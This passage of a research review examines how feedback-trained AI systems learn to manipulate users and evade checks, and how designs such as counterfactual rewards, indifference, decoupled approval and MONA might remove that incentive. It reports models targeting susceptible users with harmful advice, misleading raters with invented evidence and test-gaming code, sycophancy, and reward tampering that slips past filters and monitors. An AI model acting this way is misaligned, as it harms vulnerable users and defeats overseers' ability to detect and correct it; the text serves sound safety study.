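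The researchers also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the user's background, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user painfully, but the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so this is weak evidence about the model's aims. The argument for shaping depends only on whether influencing people raises the score, not on those aims. Anyone who monitored this model for hostile reasoning would mostly have found reasoning that expressed concern for the user.

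### Two users in a hundred

Many people would give a therapist chatbot a poor rating for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the therapy setting into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who didn't. The background notes on susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the notes on the others suggested that they were independent.

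Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. The size of the susceptible group made almost no difference to how harmful the model was towards them. A companion post of the same title suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, just as a model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text. If a service collects a million ratings, 2% of them still amounts to 20,000 examples.

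This result weakens one reason for optimism about learning from real users. The engineers who retrain Cursor's coding model argued that real users are hard to fool, so an attempt to cheat them reveals a problem to fix. Here, 98% of the users were hard to fool, and a model that encouraged everyone's worst ideas would have received poor ratings. The model raised its average rating by giving the bad replies mostly to the other 2%, so few of the users who would complain ever saw them.

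Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever the truth) didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model, probably because nothing in the benchmark questions resembled a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues then tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so developers who relied on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

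The other method used GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy setting, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations and eventually rejected nearly all of them, but the model still became harmful. Among the borderline conversations that passed, slightly more encouraging replies received higher ratings, and the model apparently extended this pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. A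 measure against misleading users about the work thus led the model to do more to change what they said they wanted. The filter was also less likely to flag this behaviour, because discouraging a user with a remark about the weather looks like ordinary advice.

### Objections to the simulation

One critic thought the paper's title and abstract overstated its findings. The users were simulated, and the notes identified which of them were gullible, so the model hadn't needed to work out whom it could manipulate. The critic considered the experiment a toy demonstration of a modest lesson, that developers shouldn't make the user the main source of feedback.

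Carroll, replying online as micahcarroll, agreed that labelling users as gullible had been "a poor choice on our part". But he thought the label had probably made the behaviour harder to learn, because a safety-trained model is initially more careful with users who seem vulnerable. He added that these users weren't gullible in general, since they gave good ratings for encouragement but couldn't be persuaded to give them for hard truths.

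Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were susceptible, support his reply. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the first group faster than it had with the original labels. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, so it didn't need a label but made many mistakes without one. Carroll accepted that researchers should test further how well models can identify susceptible people through conversation.

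The use of simulation is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues admit that a booking tool which always fails is unrealistic, as is a world in which trying something harmful reliably leads to better ratings. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. For that, it is enough if a small minority of real people rate replies as the simulated users did. They decided against an experiment on real users because it would have been very expensive and, with topics like addiction and violence, possibly unethical.

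The critic also pointed to an earlier study by Denison and colleagues, who had used a series of training tasks to encourage a model to tamper with its own reward. The model did so in only 7 of 36,000 trials, and arguably in fewer. Carroll guessed that the behaviour in his own experiments was easier to learn. A slightly more flattering or evasive reply earned a slightly better rating, so the model could improve in small steps. Editing a reward has to happen more or less in one step, which random variation seldom produces. If he is right, training will tend to produce forms of influence that work a little even when the model does them badly, such as leading questions and selective advice.

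### What happened with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether RLHF makes models better at a task or only better at convincing people that they have done it. Williams and colleagues thought that this study with real people made their own results more credible.

In the reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained one reading model with a reward model specific to the task and another with one built from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem,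 because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked code with two or three simple tests.

| | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | How often raters accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

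The models' accuracy hardly improved. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and subtly faulty reasoning. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' tests but failed others.

These models misled people about the quality of their work, but the raters wanted correct answers both before and after the training. The experiment is therefore evidence about one part of the argument for shaping, the claim that training will lead a model to influence people's judgement when that is easier than doing what they want.

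In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the experiment had made it unusually easy for the model to learn to mislead people. They had intended to build on the reading task, but noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story, so it couldn't recognise the right answer.

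They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to read a long text. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper hadn't mentioned this and had presented its setup as standard practice. Their own evidence also has gaps, since they repeated only one of the three experiments, used no human raters, and didn't retrain the programming model, for which the shortening was less severe. They think the shortening inflated the published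 effects, but they don't claim to have measured by how much.

The two sets of results fit together if we compare how much a model could raise its score by sounding right and by being right. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by sounding right. Once it has the whole story, it can often score higher by being right, and training then improves its accuracy. The inequality for cake and death similarly implies that an AI that defines values by answers has less to gain from a leading question when it can satisfy the honest answer well. But giving the model the whole story worked because the story contained the correct answer, and there is no such source to give an AI where a person's values are underdetermined.

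The criticism also removes some of the support that Williams and colleagues had claimed for their simulations. Carroll worked on both papers, and he and his co-authors distinguish between ratings from paid raters and ratings from users. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence about ordinary training on paid raters' feedback. But they think optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say that training on users' feedback has already caused this in a real product.

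### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

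OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

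This is the best public evidence that the problem can affect a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its training data was. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own and "may have played a part" in combination. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

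OpenAI's checks before the release failed to catch the sycophancy. The new model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. The trial measured approval through ratings, comparisons and usage, so it depended on much the same user responses as the new reward signal. A model that had become better at pleasing people in the moment would therefore have scored higher in the trial. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

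Flattery also differs from the failure that Armstrong predicted. The model told users what they wanted to hear, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it led them to want things that were easier to provide. Fuelling someone's anger may well change what she wants, but OpenAI reports no measurements of this. The episode does support the premise that it is easier to win people's approval than to do them good. It also shows how a developer can discover such a problem in time, since the behaviour was obvious to millions of people within days. The simulated model that targeted 2% of its users would have attracted much less attention.

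### Moving an answer by changing the question

The argument that an AI has an incentive to shape people's answers also depends on those answers being easy to change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in their game about a vehicle that collects coins, in which every participant had learned the same reward function. In the condition that changed only the question, one group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

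The effects were small. The question about outcomes moved answers significantly in the intended direction, while the question about decisions had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect or given a wrong estimate of its size. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The answers instead shifted significantly towards the method in which people judge the quality of the decisions.

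Training worked better than rewording. People who had practised a method of comparing paths used it much more consistently afterwards. When they moved to a new game with different rules, those who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but the training had no significant effect on those who had learned to judge decisions. The researchers suspect that the second method had tired people out.

These researchers wanted more accurate data and didn't favor any particular answer. Their results suggest that a person who writes one or two alternative questions can't count on moving answers far, or even in the intended direction. An AI that asks millions of people could try many wordings and keep those that worked. Training searched in a similar way in the simulated conversations, where a small improvement in the rating was enough to guide the next step.

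### Moving an answer by argument

Conversation can have a much larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The figures below show how much further opinion moved than after a non-political chat.

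| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win a £1,000 prize. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but their improvement wasn't statistically significant. After allowing for chance, the researchers found that none of the 275 people they assessed individually in these experiments was measurably more persuasive than the AI. In another experiment, AI was more than three times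 as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Such a limit would make an AI less persuasive, but one that moves opinion by 10 points in a quarter of an hour still has a lot of influence over the answers.

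Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The cake-and-death inequality depends on a similar quantity, which is how much the AI can raise the probability of the easier answer. If none of the opponents would otherwise have changed sides, the AI raised that probability by 0.48. If the two scores differ by 2 points, it would gain 0.96 points from the conversation. The true gain would be smaller, because some people give a different answer the second time anyway.

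A change of mind after hearing relevant facts isn't necessarily a bad result, and Nora's answer about running may be better once she knows more about knees. But while the experimenters gave the AI a side to argue for, an AI that defined people's values by their answers would argue for whichever answer it could satisfy more easily, and it would be just as able to select facts that favoured its side.

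In these experiments, the whole conversation was about the policy. Hints dropped into conversations about other things might change opinions much less. But when answers define values, the AI has to raise the subject to ask about it. It can then argue openly, and an answer changed by open persuasion counts like any other. The AI also needs to affect what the person says only when it records the answer. A well-placed question may do this without changing her lasting opinion. In the 1948 survey about journalists, the order of the questions changed people's answers, although nobody had argued for anything.

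Open persuasion is risky for the AI, because people can notice it and resist. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how much noticing manipulation helps people resist it. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some participants used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics, explained the aim they might serve and tracked those tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of participants who saw no warnings, and they judged the advice to be more biased.

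If warnings reduced the AI's influence in the last example by the same proportion, its gain from shaping would fall from 0.96 to about 0.21, and a modest penalty or effort would outweigh it. But the interface has to recognise the influence. Smith and colleagues built it around 17 known tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority. In an early trial, the model's manipulation was so obvious that participants often spotted it themselves, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Training could also make a model's manipulation subtler if the warnings lowered its ratings, as happened with the filter in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about the ticket and began asking about the weather.

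## Ways to remove the incentive

Warnings and filters are meant to stop an AI from shaping people's answers, but they leave its incentive to do so in place. Designers could instead remove the incentive. The argument that an AI will shape answers fails if any of its five premises is false, and researchers have found ways to challenge most of them.

### What the person would have said

The AI has an incentive to manipulate a person's answers partly because its actions can change the answers that define the person's values. Designers can instead define those values by the answers the person would have given without the AI, which its actions can't change.

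*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains the idea with an envelope. If designers tell a new AI to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change its objective. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour's time, it can write a convenient reward itself, so the process is highly riggable. But they could instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if they had never turned the AI on. Forging a note would then not help the AI, because the note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

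The same method makes any learning process ρ uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π, such as doing nothing, and work out what ρ would have concluded in each environment μ if the AI had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The policy the AI actually follows doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The AI can learn more about its environment, but it can't change what would have happened there under the default. If the default for the child choosing a career is to ask his mother, his reward function is whatever she would say, even if he never asks her.

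The paper tests this on a grid of twelve squares. Money (for a banker) is one square north of the starting point, and a stethoscope (for a doctor) is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Taking the money scores 10 under the banker function, taking the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1. The researchers trained two agents by trial and error. The standard agent gives each function a probability of 0.5 until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer the mother would give if the agent walked straight to her. The scores below use the mother's function, which the researchers treated as correct.

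| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |
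| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to ask her before the answer counts, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it knows that asking would commit it to the doctor function, so it doesn't ask. It keeps an even mixture of the two functions, under which the money is worth 5, and expects to score 4.9. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and it expects to score 5.2. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object.

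The third result depends on the researchers' decision to trust the mother. If the father's answer were the correct one, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The pointless trip and the refusal to ask are better evidence for the method, because the trip wastes 0.4 under either function and the refusal means ignoring an answer that both parents agree on.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt and colleagues found that counterfactual evaluation is one of the design conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. But the method has several drawbacks.

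Designers have to get every detail of the rule right before they switch the AI on, down to what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Fixing the rule protects the AI's objective from manipulation, but it also prevents designers from correcting the objective later. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues for keeping the ability to make corrections. If an AI continually updates its reward function, its designers can watch what it does and correct it, so the initial specification doesn't need to be as good.

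The AI also has to work out what a person would have said in a world that nobody observes. One solution is to make that world real some of the time. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a question-answering system, designed by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, that does this. The designers train the system only on answers that no supervisor has read. Similarly, Nora's AI could stay silent on one randomly chosen day in ten while someone else asks what she wants. But if it has spent the other nine days discouraging her from running, her answer on the tenth will reflect that.

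Finally, the answers Nora would have given if she had never had the AI may be a poor guide to what she values now. Without the AI, she would have no opinion about a breakfast it invented. She may also have learned something from the AI that she is glad to know, and those answers would not reflect it. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in natural shifts reward, which scores an AI by the preferences people would have developed without it.

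### Making the AI indifferent to the answer

The argument that an AI has an incentive to shape the answers also assumes that some answers are easier to satisfy than others. Armstrong's method, which he calls indifference, removes the advantage of the easier answer by correcting the AI's score whenever its reward function changes.

The idea began with the problem of the off button. An AI that expects its designers to switch it off has a reason to take control of the button. Armstrong adjusted the AI's values so that shutdown is worth exactly as much to it as carrying on. He didn't want to convince the AI that nobody would press the button, since giving a powerful AI a false belief could have unpredictable effects.

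A similar correction works for answers. Let *u* be the AI's present reward function and *v* the one that a person's answer would give it. After the change, the AI maximises

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

Here *u* → *v* means that the change happens, and *u* → *u* means that something blocks it. The formula subtracts the AI's expected score under its new function and adds what it would have scored under the old one. Armstrong sends the signal for the change through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "would have scored" has a definite meaning.

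Suppose an AI starts with the cake function and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If the person says "death", the AI adopts the death function, subtracts 3 and adds 1. Causing three deaths now scores 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and baking a cake scores 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, so the AI obeys the answer. But it would also have scored 1 if she had said "cake", so it can't raise its score by asking a leading question instead of a plain one.

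*Indifference and compensatory rewards* describes the correction as the difference between two expected values, which here is 1 − 3 = −2. The AI recalculates this difference when the change happens, so it stays indifferent even if it gains new abilities. If it learns to cause thirty deaths, the correction becomes 1 − 30 = −29, and "death" is still worth 1. If the designers had instead rescaled the two functions in advance, they would have to rescale them again.

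Indifference doesn't require a definition of manipulation or a theory of human psychology. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say that such methods work even when nobody fully understands what the agent's reward implies. The drawback is that the AI has no reason to care whether it learns anything. It gains nothing by asking Nora what she wants, and it may take apart the microphone she speaks into if it needs spare parts. Armstrong makes this point about the off button, which an indifferent AI might dismantle for raw materials. It might also build other AIs that can't update their values. Designers could add a reward for learning, which would make the AI less than perfectly indifferent, although Armstrong thinks they could calculate by how much.

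An indifferent AI can also plan badly, because before the change it acts as if its present values will last forever. Suppose it can bake two cakes today or three tomorrow, and it knows that it will switch to the death function tonight. An AI that kept the cake function would wait for the three cakes, so the indifferent AI waits too and never bakes any. Similarly, an AI working towards Nora's run might book a coach for half past six even though it knows that at six she will choose to sleep.

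*Human Control* (2023) describes the same effect in an AI with an off switch, which pursues its normal objective as though it could never receive a shutdown instruction. One critic of Armstrong's proposal argued that this amounts to giving the AI a false belief. Armstrong replied that the AI knows the change is coming but gains nothing by using that knowledge. The critic answered that he had yet to see a case in which the two designs behaved differently. The critic seems to be right about the behaviour, though an AI with accurate beliefs may still be easier for its designers to understand.

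*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of the correction, in which an AI that shuts down receives the reward it was expecting when it reached the button. This AI is indifferent to whether someone presses the button, but it may still take a route that avoids the button. *All the indifference designs* describes a different fault in a version that scores plans only by what happens if a certain event occurs. The AI then tries to maximize the reward in that event, even if doing so makes the event less likely. For example, it might build an oven that produces a thousand cakes only if the signal to change its values fails, which almost never happens.

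Indifference also doesn't prevent accidental influence. If the AI asks Nora about her run at six because it happens to be free then, she will say "sleep", and the AI will adopt that answer as readily as it would have adopted "the run". The timing of the question determines her answer, even though the AI has no motive to get one answer or the other.

### Counting only the first reaction

Designers could try to limit both accidental and deliberate influence by using only answers that the AI has had little chance to affect. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the observation that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an essay isn't thinking about her taste in music, but she could describe it if a friend asked.

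The post defines a hypothetical as a short intervention that would bring such a preference to mind. It could be a question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person only has to think of two situations and judge one to be better, and doesn't have to reply. The judgement counts only if the intervention would be the first in a given period, such as a week. This is meant to keep the AI from changing a person's values while trying to learn them.

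The hypotheticals can include questions the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. The AI would record her first reaction rather than the view she might reach after years of discussion with it.

Nobody could ask a person all these questions, and only one of them could be asked first, so the AI would have to estimate what she would think in each case. According to the post, the reactions are also likely to contradict one another, especially on unfamiliar subjects. One reader asked whether the method would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices they would later defend for the sake of consistency. The reply was that it would do a bit of both, but that the later defence doesn't matter because the questions are hypothetical and nobody would be affected afterwards by having answered them.

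In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. The average price across many hypothetical times and wordings is about 5.5. The person gives different prices in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and also reacts to hearing, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. An AI could give the evening prices more weight because there are fewer of them, which would raise the average slightly. It could also try to decide which of the three selves best represents the person, and whether the liking for handmade things is a real preference or a passing feeling.

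These decisions can change the result a lot, even when the person is honest and the AI hasn't influenced any of the answers. Suppose the person gives four morning prices of 4, four midday prices of 6 and two evening prices of 7.5. The plain average is 5.5. Giving each time of day equal weight raises it to about 5.8, and using only the evening prices raises it to 7.5.

Armstrong thinks that in practice the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It could still do better than a crude guess by studying how the same person prices other things. For example, if they usually offer more in the evening, the AI can adjust for that when it has only one price for the violin.

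One reader doubted that the later answers were the tainted ones, because we usually expect people's opinions to improve as they think for longer. If we count only first reactions in the 1948 survey about journalists, a minority of Americans wanted to admit Communist journalists, although a large majority wanted the Soviet Union to admit American ones. The rule removes the effect of question order by discarding the answers people gave after they had noticed that the two cases were alike, but some of us would prefer those answers.

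A first reaction also depends on how the question is worded. In the ideal version, every possible short question contributes, so the AI can't gain an advantage by choosing one. In practice, the AI has to choose its wording, and a single sentence can be enough to lead the answer, as in the question about cake and death. The method therefore reduces the effect of the AI's actions on the answers but doesn't eliminate it, and it prevents slow persuasion much better than it prevents a single leading question.

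### Approving one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues begin with an example that closely resembles defining a person's values by her answers. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and tries to raise her expected satisfaction. Over time, it may learn to change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, or to get her into the habit of giving high ratings. Their remedy still lets the assistant's actions affect her ratings, but prevents it from learning to choose actions because of that effect.

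Suppose an AI can either make Nora coffee or flatter her. She would honestly rate the coffee at 1 and the flattery at 0, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, coffee earns 1 and flattery earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the AI learns to flatter.

With decoupled approval, the AI makes two independent choices at each step. It carries out one action and asks Nora to rate the other. If *k* is the action she rates, δ(*k*) is her honest rating and *c* is whatever the action the AI really took has added, the recorded rating is

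$$\tilde{d} = \delta(k) + c$$

Training then makes the AI more likely to choose *k* if the rating is high. If the AI flatters her half the time, *c* averages 5 whichever action she is rating. Coffee averages 6 and flattery averages 5, so coffee leads by 1, as in her honest ratings. Flattery raises both scores equally, so the AI learns to make coffee.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to a system in which a person approves each action before the AI takes it. In that system, an action can't corrupt its rating because the person has already given it. Decoupled approval has a similar effect, but the AI doesn't have to wait for permission at every step.

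The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried two common learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
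|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on total reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

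The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often they move by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse.

The detector worked well on an agent that wasn't training against it. When the researchers used it in training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The language model that stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging customers responded similarly to a filter. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, and the approval given in these experiments didn't take tampering into account.

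That source was a program that could already play the game well. Real people would make mistakes, and Uesato and colleagues expect them to find it harder to judge an action the AI hasn't taken, because they have to imagine its consequences. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate.

The method's most serious limitation for answer-defined values is that it assumes tampering affects all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues note that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating of the action the AI took. Suppose flattery doesn't improve Nora's mood but convinces her that flattery is good for her, so she adds 10 only when she rates flattery. If the AI flatters her half the time, flattery gets an average of 5 and coffee gets 1, so training favours flattery. If the AI flatters her only 5% of the time, flattery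 gets 0.5 and coffee still rates higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may remain safe when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

Persuasion usually changes a person's opinion of one particular thing, as when an argument for sleeping late raises Nora's opinion of sleeping late and not of everything else. Decoupled approval is therefore a good defence against an AI that pleases people in general or interferes with the record of their answers, but a weaker one against an AI that argues for a particular answer.

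### Looking only one step ahead

Most of the improvement in the apple game came before the researchers added decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered in 18% to 26% of episodes, compared with 78% for agents trained the ordinary way. They optimized only for approval of their next action, so they threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for one.

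A short horizon can remove the incentive by making the AI lose more than it gains from shaping an answer. The loss comes now and most of the gain comes later, so an AI that ignores later rewards has less reason to shape the answer. Unfortunately, it also has less reason to do anything useful that takes time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI maximises only its reward for the present step, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who predicts how useful the step will be later:

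$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval. The AI can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer understands why each step is a good idea. The overseer must not wait to see how things turn out, because the AI would then have a reason to produce impressive results by any means.

In the cake-and-death example, a plain question is worth 1.2 to an ordinary AI and a leading question is worth 2.6, because the AI counts the deaths it will cause after hearing the answer. With MONA, the AI chooses a question based only on the overseer's rating of it. If the overseer gives 1 to the plain question and 0 to the leading one, the AI asks the plain one, regardless of how many deaths the AI could cause later.

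In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers had held back. Both training methods used exactly the same feedback. Easy tests are like answers that are easy to satisfy, because both give the AI a target it can hit without doing what people want.

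In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loans. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Unlike the model trained with MONA, the ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

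In a third experiment, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a grid. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9% of games.

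These results depend on a good overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of a rewritten loan application on a fixed model's later decision about it, the AI went back to hinting at nationality. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the box game with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In his best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of games. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and thinks it had mostly failed to learn the task. So the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would remain safe with an agent that could play well.

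Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the AI's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the incentive to influence the overseer's present approval remains. The AI may still try to convince the overseer that a bad step is a good one. MONA also can't stop a model from flattering someone in a single reply or asking a leading question that appeals to its overseer. The researchers advise designers to make each step small enough for people to judge and to combine MONA with other methods.

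MONA also makes a system less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

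A short horizon can even encourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention at first but later reduces users' trust in the service. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can take into account that the lost trust outweighs the extra attention. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An overseer who thinks about the future could reject clickbait on the system's behalf, but only if they notice its effect on users.

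### Allowing for human irrationality

In the remaining approach, the AI treats a person's answers as evidence of their values, not as the definition of its objective. It uses a model of human irrationality to decide how much weight to give each answer. Like Christiano's Bayesian agent, it then has no reason to cause an answer that it would have to ignore. This approach needs no penalty, correction or short horizon.

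Such a model can also handle questions that are only slightly leading. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that a person values death, and that a certain question gets "death" from 95% of people who value death and 60% of people who value cake. After she says "death", the probability that she values it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.15$$

Causing three deaths is then worth about 0.45 and baking a cake about 0.85, so the AI bakes the cake. But this decision depends on a single estimate of how people respond to pressure. If the AI wrongly estimates that only 10% of people who value cake would give that answer, the probability rises to 0.51, and the AI causes three deaths.

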